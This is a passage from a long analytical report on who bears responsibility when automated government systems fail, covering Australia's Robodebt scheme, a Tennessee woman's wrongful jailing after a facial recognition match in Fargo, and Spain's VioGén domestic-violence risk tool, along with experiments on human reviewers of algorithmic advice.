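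We have some evidence of how Social Services might have responded. By January 2017 its senior officials knew that the scheme used averaging, and they still had the 2014 warning. They obtained a legal opinion that relied on much the same "last resort" argument, and did not ask Human Services to stop. The comparison is imperfect because it is easier to block a proposal than to admit that a running program is illegal. Still, Wilson had insisted on the legal objection in 2015 and was defending the scheme two years later.

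The effect of Wilson's own deception is harder to judge. The scheme was most vulnerable in early 2017, when the press was hostile and the online system had paused. An Ombudsman's report questioning the scheme's legality could have ended it, or at least deprived ministers of their best defence. But the Ombudsman eventually had both pieces of legal advice, which contradicted each other, and an explanation that made little sense, yet he chose not to raise the legal question in his report. He returned to it in 2018, accepted another weak answer, and then let Human Services dissuade him from mentioning legality in a 2019 report. The Ombudsman's task would have been easier if Wilson had been more candid, but the Ombudsman already had good reason to doubt what the departments told him.

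The tribunal rulings are the strongest evidence that the scheme could continue without anyone lying. From 2017, some tribunal members set aside debts, ruling that an average does not prove what someone earned. Human Services corrected the individual debt each time and kept averaging everyone else's income. Its own rules required it to refer such rulings to Social Services, which could have appealed, but it seldom referred them.

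This worked because few people could see the pattern in the tribunal's decisions. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private, with only the recipient present, and did not publish its decisions, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains. An appeal would have made the reasoning public. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the lack of appeals "shielded" Social Services from bad publicity. Some officials did not know what the tribunal was deciding. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

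In 2021 the Federal Court said the Commonwealth could have prevented the hardship if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or appealed against them (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*). The Commonwealth could have done either whether or not Withnell and Wilson were honest.

Even clear legal advice did not stop the scheme promptly. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. The department neither asked for a final version nor acted on the draft. In March 2019 government lawyers gave Human Services similar advice in a court case over one woman's debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, but it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General. The Solicitor-General gave his opinion in September, and the government stopped relying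 solely on averaging in November, 15 months after the Clayton Utz draft.

The scheme would probably have started later, or in a different form, if Withnell had been honest, and it might have ended sooner if Wilson had been. But once it was running, officials had several sound reasons to stop it that neither Withnell nor Wilson had concealed, and it still continued for more than two years.

### What the two explanations leave out

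Many people call Robodebt a systemic failure, and that description can become an excuse. The Australian Public Service Commission, which held no single person accountable for the scheme, described very senior officials blaming their peers, superiors and junior staff. Almost all of those who cited overwork in their defence were senior executives. One received an average of 4,000 emails a month, or about 190 every working day. Nobody could read that many carefully, and a junior official who forwarded a warning might reasonably take silence for approval. But senior executives had the most power to change how information reached them, so overload is an especially poor excuse for them.

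Ministers can use the faults of officials in a similar way. AAP reports that after the NACC cleared him, Morrison said he had relied on his department's advice and the advice was wrong. The NACC accepted his evidence that he had never asked officials to avoid legislation. This resolves the corruption allegation, but it doesn't explain why a minister who had agreed to explore a change in the law did not ask, a month later, why the proposal no longer needed one. The Australian Government, under the party that replaced his, holds that the ministers of the time bear ultimate responsibility.

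Naming individuals, however, leaves much of the scheme unexplained. Withnell and Wilson did not write the letters that lacked a phone number, and their lies are not why the tribunal's decisions were private. The NACC made no recommendations because it considered the changes made after the Royal Commission sufficient to prevent similar corruption. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, welcomed the two findings but called for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

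The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme tried to address both deception and failures that involve no deception. It recommended attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals and giving officials a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, which would make deceptions like Withnell's and Wilson's harder. It also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions and considering a body to audit automated decisions, measures that would help even when every official is honest.

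The pressures at Human Services help explain why Withnell lied, but he is still to blame. Some officials involved in the scheme raised concerns, but their superiors did not always act on them.

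## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, spent 163 days in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She says she had never visited Fargo, which is more than 1,000 miles away. The police suspected her because facial recognition software, which searches a database for the faces most like a given one, had linked her to a photograph. A detective, a prosecutor, a judge, US marshals and two jails handled her case, and nearly all of them could point to someone else who seemed to have checked the evidence. No inquiry has found deception of the kind that helped Robodebt survive.

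### How a photograph produced a suspect

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army ID withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts in Fargo. Police in West Fargo, a neighbouring city with its own force, were investigating a similar fraud. They ran the photo on a fake ID through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of photos collected from social media and other websites. It returned Lipps's Facebook profile as a possible match. West Fargo says it shared the result at Fargo's request, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*.

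The result implicated Lipps in the Fargo thefts only if three things were true:

1. The face on the card was hers, and not that of someone who looked like her.
2. The card from West Fargo was the one the thief had used in Fargo on 9 May.
3. The woman carrying the card was the woman pictured on it.

Fargo's detectives assumed the second, as David Zibolski, then their chief, acknowledged in WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. The third is doubtful for any fake ID, because a forger can use anybody's picture. A search using the banks' surveillance photos would have helped test it, but Zibolski said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had submitted those photos too.

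A detective compared Lipps with the woman in the footage and wrote that they seemed to match in facial features, body type and hairstyle, PPC Land reports. Jay Greenwood, the public defender who represented Lipps, told KFGO that the checking more or less ended with a look at her Facebook page. Zibolski said investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI", but he did not say what they were.

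A detective who confirms a match by eye learns almost nothing new, because the software has already selected people for their resemblance to a thief. If one American adult in a million looks enough like the thief to satisfy a detective, that is about 260 people. A search of a large enough database would probably return one of them even if the thief's own picture were missing.

### What each person relied on

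| Who | What they had to decide | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo investigator | Whether the search had produced a useful lead | Clearview's software |
| Fargo detective, until 2 June | Whether to send the case to the prosecutor | West Fargo's match, and the belief that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos |
| Cass County State's Attorney (the prosecutor), 2 June to 1 July | Whether to bring charges | The detective's investigation |
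| Judge, 1 July | Whether there was probable cause, and whether to authorise extradition | The detective's account and the prosecutor's decision |
| US marshals, 14 July | Whether they had found the woman named in the warrant | The judge's decision |
| Tennessee authorities, until late October | Whether they could hold her and hand her over | The warrant, and an unrelated probation case |
| Cass County jail, from 30 October | Whether it had a lawful order to hold her | The warrant and the bail order |

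The detectives' mistaken belief comes from Zibolski's own account. The other entries in the last column mostly follow from what each job involves.

Zibolski at first cited these reviews as proof that the system had worked. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the prosecutor and then the judge had each found probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime. But both relied on what the detective had collected. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that anyone investigated whether she had been in North Dakota, so the prosecutor and judge could not have learned from the file that she hadn't.

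The prosecutor and judge could still have asked for more information. FOX 35 Orlando's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* describes charging documents that mention the police's use of facial recognition. The prosecutor's office had the case for 29 days, long enough to ask which picture the police had searched with and what else connected Lipps to Fargo. It might not have received the right answer, since in March 2026 the police department at first said that the match came from the state's intelligence centre, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. The State's Attorney, Kim Hegvik, did not answer WDAY Radio's questions about the charges, according to its article *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*.

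The marshals had little reason to doubt the warrant. They had to find the Angela Lipps it named, and they did. Checking her identity would not have revealed the mistake, because she was the person named in the warrant.

Tennessee's courts could not reopen the question of probable cause either. In *Michigan v. Doran* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a state asked to hand over a prisoner may not review the requesting state's finding of probable cause. It may consider whether the prisoner is a fugitive, which normally means that she was in the requesting state when the crime took place. Lipps could in principle have used her bank records to show that she was not in North Dakota at the time, but she would have had to do so from jail. Greenwood says Lipps told the authorities from the beginning that she had never been to the state.

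### Why she spent 163 days in jail

Lipps's legal complaint dates her arrest to 11 July 2025, according to WIVK's *Tennessee Woman Sues Fargo, Former Detective After Wrongful Arrest* (2026), but the police and her own fundraising page give 14 July. According to the police timeline, local officers arrested her, but Lipps and most reports say US marshals did. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 December and the jail released her the next day. If 14 July is right, she was held for 108 days in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota, somewhat less than the six months that many reports give.

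The bad match may not explain all 108 days Lipps was held in Tennessee, because she faced an alleged probation violation in an older, unrelated case. Greenwood says in Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother* that Lipps fought extradition, while the police say she waived it. She may have fought it at first and waived it later, since Tennessee did not report the waiver until 20 October. Fargo police say they could not determine whether the probation case or the extradition dispute kept her there.

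The delay in North Dakota is easier to explain, because the Cass County jail notifies the prosecutor when it books someone, but not the police force that investigated the case. The jail booked Lipps on 30 October, and a judge set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay. Fargo's detective learned she was there only when the prosecutor mentioned it on 5 December, after she had spent 36 days in the jail.

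Greenwood meanwhile obtained bank records showing her depositing Social Security checks and buying gas and cigarettes near her home at the time of the thefts. The detective interviewed her on 19 December. She was free 19 days after the detective heard where she was. At that pace, a phone call to the detective on the day the jail booked her would have led to her release by about 18 November.

Fargo police may have missed an earlier warning. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports that the woman's lawyers say they had seen an email of 14 July informing various North Dakota law enforcement staff of her arrest. If Fargo police were among the recipients, their statement that they first heard of the arrest in December is wrong.

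### No malice, but possibly negligence

In mid-March 2026 Zibolski said he did not believe his department had made mistakes, but on 24 March he acknowledged several. According to KFGO (2026), he had found no sign of "malicious or intentional conduct" and thought the cause was "maybe a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight". He apologised to the public but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He also said the internal review might end without disciplinary action.

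Zibolski retired that week, for reasons the department says had nothing to do with the case. His successor, Travis Stefonowicz, called the review comprehensive and conceded that the original investigation could have been more complete. By early December, no discipline had been publicly reported.

Zibolski's statement leaves open the possibility that someone did wrong. An absence of malice makes a crime or corruption unlikely, but "an oversight" by someone who owes other people care is close to a definition of negligence. Lipps's lawyers essentially allege negligence, saying the police did not check her travel or financial records or arrange a fair identification by witnesses. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) adds, in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), that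 police had the thief's fingerprints and DNA. He compares a match to an anonymous tip, which detectives would try to corroborate. Detectives would not need to understand facial recognition to corroborate a match.

West Fargo's response to the same match is the best evidence of what a careful officer would have done. Lipps states in her complaint that the West Fargo investigator treated the result as a lead and did not seek a warrant, because nothing else connected her to the crimes. West Fargo confirms that it lacked the evidence to charge anyone for the fraud there. The comparison is imperfect because Fargo was investigating different incidents and had its own footage. But it does not depend on hindsight, because the West Fargo investigator made that judgement before anyone knew about the bank records.

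The department had no separate policy on facial recognition, and a prosecutor and a judge both accepted the case. This excuses some of the detective's ignorance about how such software fails, but it is a poor excuse for not checking whether a suspect from Tennessee had been in Fargo.

### What Fargo could have learned from other cities

In 2018 a thief stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police used facial recognition software to compare a still from the shop's video with driver's licence photos, and the software returned an old picture of Robert Williams. A Detroit detective put the picture in a photo line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. She chose Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

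Detroit had the strongest reason to learn from this case, but in February 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. They too had relied on a facial recognition match followed by a photo line-up. In June 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 and accepted new rules:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a match.
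- They may not put someone in a line-up solely because of a match. They first need independent and reliable evidence that connects the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks.
- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to obtain a warrant.

The rule on line-ups is relevant to the Lipps case. One of her lawyers, Eric Rice, suggests that Fargo should have shown witnesses her photo alongside photos of about five other people. That might have cleared her, but a witness asked to choose between one lookalike and several people who don't resemble the culprit may well choose the lookalike, as one did in Williams's case. Bank or travel records are safer evidence because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

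Wessler counts 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. He thinks the true number is much higher, because police often do not tell judges or defence lawyers that they used the technology. In several of the known cases, the suspect lived far from the scene of the alleged crime. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how software matched Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, to the man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, on the other side of the state. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for six days over thefts in Louisiana, where he said he had never been.

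A police department could reasonably have missed this danger in 2019, but missing it by June 2025 is harder to excuse. The Williams case had been national news for five years, and the ACLU of Minnesota (2023) had sued over an arrest involving facial recognition in that neighboring state. Detroit's settlement had supplied rules that any force could copy. A department the size of Fargo's cannot follow every lawsuit in the country, but the Williams case alone showed the danger.

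Fargo had no policy on facial recognition, although its detectives sometimes asked outside centres to run searches. Stefonowicz explains that this was because Fargo did not own or operate the software, but what a detective does with a result matters as much as who ran the search.

Zibolski also said the department's leaders had not known about West Fargo's system and would not have allowed detectives to use it. Yet Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department* cites city records of a $1,000 payment to Clearview in 2020. On Thompson's test, not knowing about this particular system would not excuse the leaders if they should have foreseen that detectives would eventually receive a bad match from some source.

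### Why a "lead only" warning fails

Clearview says its software generates leads and "does not make identifications". According to Biometric Update, it requires police agencies to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive" and need further research. But Clearview's customer was West Fargo, and Fargo had no contract with any facial recognition company, so Fargo's detectives never had to make that acknowledgement.

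People can also turn a lead into an identification as they describe it to one another. At the news conference, Zibolski said West Fargo's system had "made that identification of Ms. Lipps", then corrected himself and called her "a potential suspect". A judge who reads that software identified someone has no reason to suspect that the software's maker would object to the word "identified".

People who review a case later may not learn that there was a facial recognition match. In Reid's case, a Louisiana detective's warrant application attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition, so the judge could not have known to ask how reliable the software was.

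In Detroit, the detective received a report naming Williams, with a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. He investigated further, but the line-up he arranged had the same weakness as the match. A warning to investigate further is therefore of limited use unless it also explains what counts as independent evidence.

Fargo adopted its first policy on the subject, the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), on 25 March. It addresses several of the errors in the Lipps case:

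- A match is only a lead, and officers may not use it as the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause.
- Officers may send pictures only to approved state and federal centres, and may not use another police force's system.
- They should submit all the pictures from an incident, which would include surveillance photos.
- They must record who ran the search, what it returned and how they confirmed the person's identity.
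- A supervisor must review the case before it goes to a prosecutor, to ensure that independent evidence supports the match.

The last rule is probably the most valuable, because it makes someone look for missing evidence before the case leaves the department. But the policy's examples of how to confirm an identity include "review of open social media accounts" alongside interviews and bank records, and the detective apparently did look at Lipps's Facebook page. Social media can show where someone was on a given day, but the policy doesn't distinguish checking that from comparing faces again, so a supervisor could follow it and still approve the same case.

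The policy also does not require officers to tell the judge about the match or its limits, although the department's own reports must include both. An emergency directive Zibolski issued on 20 March required a unit commander to approve each search, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The policy, adopted five days later, loosened this safeguard by letting a lower-ranking unit supervisor approve a search and notify the commander.

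Fargo officers now also read the Cass County jail's list of new prisoners every day. That would have alerted them to Lipps at the end of October, but not during her months in Tennessee.

### The lawsuit against Fargo

On 15 September 2026 Lipps sued the city and Lucas Heck, the detective who had requested the warrant, for $10 million. The complaint alleges false imprisonment, malicious prosecution and violations of her constitutional rights, and accuses the department of failing to train and supervise its officers, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The complaint does not accuse Heck of running the search.

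The suit does not name the prosecutor or the judge. American law gives prosecutors immunity from damages for deciding to bring charges, and judges immunity for their rulings. Heck could therefore become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision that the prosecutor and judge had approved. The term fits only partly, because Heck seems to have had the best chance to discover the mistake.

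Proving carelessness may not be enough to win a lawsuit. An officer is generally protected from constitutional claims over a warrant unless a reasonably competent officer would have seen that the evidence fell short of probable cause. A city is liable for poor training only if it showed "deliberate indifference" to people's rights. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this ordinarily requires a pattern of similar violations. Courts usually look for that pattern among the city's own employees, so the arrests in Detroit and elsewhere may not help a plaintiff much, though they are a good reason to think Fargo should have known better. The leaders' ignorance of West Fargo's system reflects badly on them as managers, but it could help the city's defence.

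Fargo denies all of the allegations. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city has asked the court to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would prevent Lipps from bringing it again. Prosecutors dropped their charges against her without prejudice, so they can refile them. In September, one of her lawyers said that the authorities had not given Lipps the specific statement of innocence she had asked for (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

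## VioGén in Spain and what human reviewers catch

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a woman's partner or former partner is to attack her again after she has reported him. Its most serious errors are scores that are too low, because they can leave a woman unprotected from a man who goes on to kill her. Officers are allowed to raise any score they think is too low, but they seldom do.

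### From the questionnaire to police protection

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. It operates everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the ministry's security department. An assessment works as follows:

1. An officer interviews the woman and should also consult witnesses, documents and the suspect.
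2. The officer, never the woman herself, fills in a questionnaire. In 2022 it had 35 questions, such as whether the man had used a weapon and whether his aggression had escalated in the last six months.
3. The software weights the answers and assigns a risk level. The ministry has published the questions but not the weights.
4. The officer may raise the level because of signs that the questionnaire does not cover, but may not lower it.
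5. The level determines the minimum protection that police must provide. It also goes to the judge who decides whether to grant a restraining order.

The table shows the levels in force since June 2025, with case numbers from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

| Level | Active cases, 31 October 2025 | Main protection | Next assessment within |
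|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | Mainly follow-up calls and safety advice | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 14,753 | Occasional patrols near her home, her workplace and her children's schools | 30 days |
| High | 988 | Frequent checks on the man's movements; police ask prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | 23 | Permanent police guard for her and intensive monitoring of him | 72 hours |

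Low-risk cases make up 85% of the total, while high-risk and extreme-risk cases together make up 1%. For most women, whether police patrol near their homes therefore depends on whether their risk is rated low or medium.

### Kept scores and later killings

Officers accept VioGén's score about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023), in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres*, conclude that VioGén works in practice like a fully automated system. The figure doesn't establish this, because officers who examined every case carefully might also agree with 95% of the scores. Officers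 also had to keep scores they thought were too high, so accepting a score didn't necessarily mean agreeing with it.

Partners or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and 2024, and police had previously assessed 247 of them with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose those women's scores. The New York Times found the scores of 98 women in reports by a judicial agency, and 55 of those scores (56%) were negligible or low.

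This result makes VioGén look worse than it is. In 2024, about 83% of women with active cases had negligible or low scores, so if the scores were unrelated to risk, we would expect about 81 of the 98 women killed to have had negligible or low scores. The actual number implies that killings were nearly four times as common among women with higher scores. This estimate is rough because the deaths go back to 2010 and the 83% is from a single point in time. It may also understate how well VioGén ranks women, since police protect those with higher scores. Still, more than half of the women killed were in the group that received the least protection.

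The ministry replied that killings are too rare to predict accurately, at about 0.03% of reported victims. It added that some happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. It credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. But VioGén grew out of a wider 2004 law, so the fall doesn't show how much the scores contributed. According to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), published evaluations are fairly positive, but critics object that the researchers who conducted them work with the government on the tool.

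No outsider has examined the formula. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit from 2018 onwards. The ministry never accepted, so in 2021 Eticas began an external audit with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed described problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their score. These women may not be typical of the hundreds of thousands whom police have assessed. But women who do not know their scores cannot point out mistakes in them, even though they know the most about the danger they face.

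### The killing of Stefany González Escarraman

In September 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who was 26, told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. Officers of the Guardia Civil, a national police force, interviewed her for about five hours. VioGén gave her the lowest of the five risk levels then in use, *no apreciado*, meaning it had detected no particular risk. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month after her complaint, he stabbed her to death in front of their children.

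The low score also made it less likely that anyone would look at her case again. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) quotes the National High Court's judgment on the killing. Under the rules at the time, officers had no deadline for reassessing a woman at this risk level unless she had a court order, and they could make her case inactive.

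Five days after her complaint, her husband walked uninvited into a council office where staff from a women's advice centre were interviewing her. They saw that she was trembling and could barely speak. The Guardia Civil was in contact with the centre on 10 October, six days before she died, but did not raise her score.

Her family claimed compensation from the state. The Council of State, which advises the government on such claims, recommended rejecting it. A dissenting opinion called the officers' assessment negligent. A medical report had recorded injuries on her and none on him, and she had earlier reported him for threatening her with a knife. His mother had witnessed the attack, but nothing in the file showed that the officers had looked for witnesses.

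On 30 September 2020 the National High Court adopted the dissent's reasoning and held the state liable. It awarded €20,000 to each of her parents and €70,000 to each of her two sons. This was less than half of what they had asked for, partly because the husband's crime and the judge's refusal had also contributed to her death.

The judgment is unclear about whether any officer was at fault. Spanish public bodies must pay for some kinds of harm even when their services have worked normally, so the court did not have to decide. It said that the officers had followed the protocol, but it also praised a dissent that accused them of not applying it. Both can be right only if following the protocol means just completing the formal steps, without having to investigate what lies behind the answers.

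The family did not seek compensation for the judge's decision, which would have required a separate finding of judicial error. As in the Lipps case, each decision-maker could point to another. The officers could say the judge was responsible for the restraining order, and the judge could cite the officers' risk score.

### When accepting a score is a fault

An officer who reviews a VioGén score is usually reviewing the result of their own answers. This makes the review weaker than it seems, because any fact the officer missed during the interview will still be missing when the score appears.

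In January 2022, near Madrid, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Police noted in their report that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbours and staff at her children's school told The New York Times that police had not interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, the officers accepted the score, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The officers could not have learned from the screen what the neighbours knew. If the police were careless, it was probably before the score, when they decided whom to interview.

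An officer who accepts a low score after a proper investigation is not at fault, even if the man later kills, unless the officer has learned something alarming that the questionnaire does not cover. Officers have the power to raise scores for that situation. The Guardia Civil's failure to act on what the advice centre had seen is therefore easier to criticise than its acceptance of the original score.

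Some police officers reject this kind of criticism. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a chief inspector admits that VioGén sometimes fails but says, "The only guilty party is the person who killed Lina." The killer bears most of the blame, but police have a duty to protect women from such men, so his guilt does not settle whether the police took reasonable care.

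The hardest case to judge is that of an officer who had no time to look further. A fair judgement of whether that officer was negligent would have to consider the impossible workload and how well ordinary reviewers notice errors.

### Experiments on reviewers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs. To help them decide, they received a prediction, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt the prediction. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

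In the first experiment, with 605 participants, those who believed the advice came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. The third tested 1,345 civil servants, who neither deferred more to the algorithm nor showed the stereotype effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently become a national affair, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

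These results show only that people treated an algorithm's advice much as they treated an expert's. They are sometimes taken as good news about automation bias, but a young officer who would defer to an experienced colleague might defer to VioGén just as readily.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination by AI systems. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

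The reviewers would have struggled to do much better, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and someone who sees a few applicants at a time may have no way to detect it. The organisation that holds all the results could find it far more easily.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even when they thought the AI's advice was poor.

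The participants in these experiments never faced a frightened woman, and their decisions affected no one. Police officers have training and know that a mistake could lead to a death, but the participants did not have a hundred other cases waiting. The experiments give us reason to expect many ordinary, well-meaning people to miss errors, but we cannot infer from them how many a Spanish police officer would miss.

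### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022), a scholar of technology policy, examines 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, as experiments like those above suggest. Worse, he argues, the policies make faulty systems look legitimate. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool because a person will make the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

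*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the second objection. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The defendant could not inspect how it worked, and some studies had raised the possibility of racial bias. The court was reassured partly because judges could disagree with the score, but it did not ask for evidence that they would recognise when a score was wrong.

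VioGén fits the argument fairly well. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that ambiguous questions and the questionnaire's timing could make scores inaccurate, and describes officers' power to raise scores as the response to this risk. It adds that VioGén is probably high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of such systems. If regulators treat the power to raise scores as sufficient oversight, they will be accepting a safeguard that officers used about one time in twenty.

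Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, says that in such an arrangement people can credit the system when it succeeds but fault the human for not monitoring it better when it fails. The officer then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The main reply to Green is that reviewers sometimes correct errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This evidence is valuable because the staff were making real decisions and did not know that anyone would later study the errors.

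A randomised trial also supports keeping people involved. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in Wisconsin in which judges decided on bail with or without a risk score. The scores did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, but replacing the judges with the scores would have made the decisions worse.

These findings are a stronger argument for keeping the reviewer than against Green's second objection. The hotline staff could compare the score with callers' accounts and other records, whereas the Fargo detective and HMRC's temporary staff largely lacked evidence of their own. An agency that relies on human review should therefore have to show that its reviewers have such evidence and use it. Even then, catching some errors doesn't justify using a tool that produces too many.

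### How many scores an officer can check

Reviewers also need time. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that approval becomes a formality once decisions arrive much faster than people can properly check them. They write about AI-generated software and give no figures, but we can estimate the gap for VioGén.

According to a Spanish police union, some officers are responsible for more than 100 women. Suppose that one officer has exactly 100, with the same mix of risk levels as the country as a whole: 85 low, 14 medium and one high. At the longest intervals the rules allow, the officer must complete 567 reassessments a year:

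- 345 for the women at low risk, each reassessed every 90 days;
- 170 for the women at medium risk, each reassessed every 30 days;
- 52 for the woman at high risk, reassessed every week.

Over 220 working days, that is 2.6 a day. Assume that a proper reassessment takes two hours, enough to speak to the woman, find out about the man's situation and check police and court records, and that patrols, court visits and new complaints take up half of the officer's seven-hour day. The officer then has time for 1.75 reassessments a day.

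| Women per officer | Reassessments due per day | Proper checks possible per day | Share properly checked | Minutes each if the officer divides the time equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 1.75 | 100% | 163 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.75 | 68% | 81 |
| 200 | 5.2 | 1.75 | 34% | 41 |

The two hours and the half-day are guesses, and changing them would change the shares. At three hours per check, even an officer with 50 women would fall slightly behind. The ministry counts 31,352 police users of VioGén, about one for every three active cases, so the average workload looks far lighter than the union's figure suggests, though many of those users presumably have other duties.

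An overloaded officer can either check two-thirds of the women properly and neglect the rest, or spend 81 minutes on each woman. Nobody would be able to tell which from the official record. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that an approval based on understanding looks the same as one based on a glance. The same was true of HMRC's manual suspensions, where a person acted on every case but no longer saw the payroll record.

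Their most pessimistic claim does not apply to VioGén. They argue that better tools and training can only postpone the problem, because AI agents can keep generating more decisions while human capacity grows slowly. But faster computers do not increase the number of women who report violence. With 100 women per officer, the police in this example would need about 47% more officer time to check everyone properly, which would be expensive but possible. The people who set police budgets therefore bear some responsibility when a review fails for lack of time, and an individual officer may bear none.

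### The revision of 2025

In January 2025 the government announced a new version, VioGén 2, which took effect on 30 June. Officials said they had long planned it, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The best-known change removed the *no apreciado* level. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad acknowledged that the label was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks that sometimes followed.

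The new label did little by itself. In November 2024 about 85% of women with active cases had one of the two lowest scores, and in October 2025 the same share had the lowest score. Most women who would once have been scored as negligible risk are presumably now scored as low risk.

The new procedures are more useful. Women at the lowest risk level now have a deadline for reassessment while their cases remain active. Escarraman had no such deadline. Officers must speak to a woman at least once before closing a low-risk case in the ordinary way, and must supervise certain more serious cases for at least three months before closing them. They have up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment, which gives them time to find witnesses. Under the instruction, they should also mark as few answers as possible "not known".

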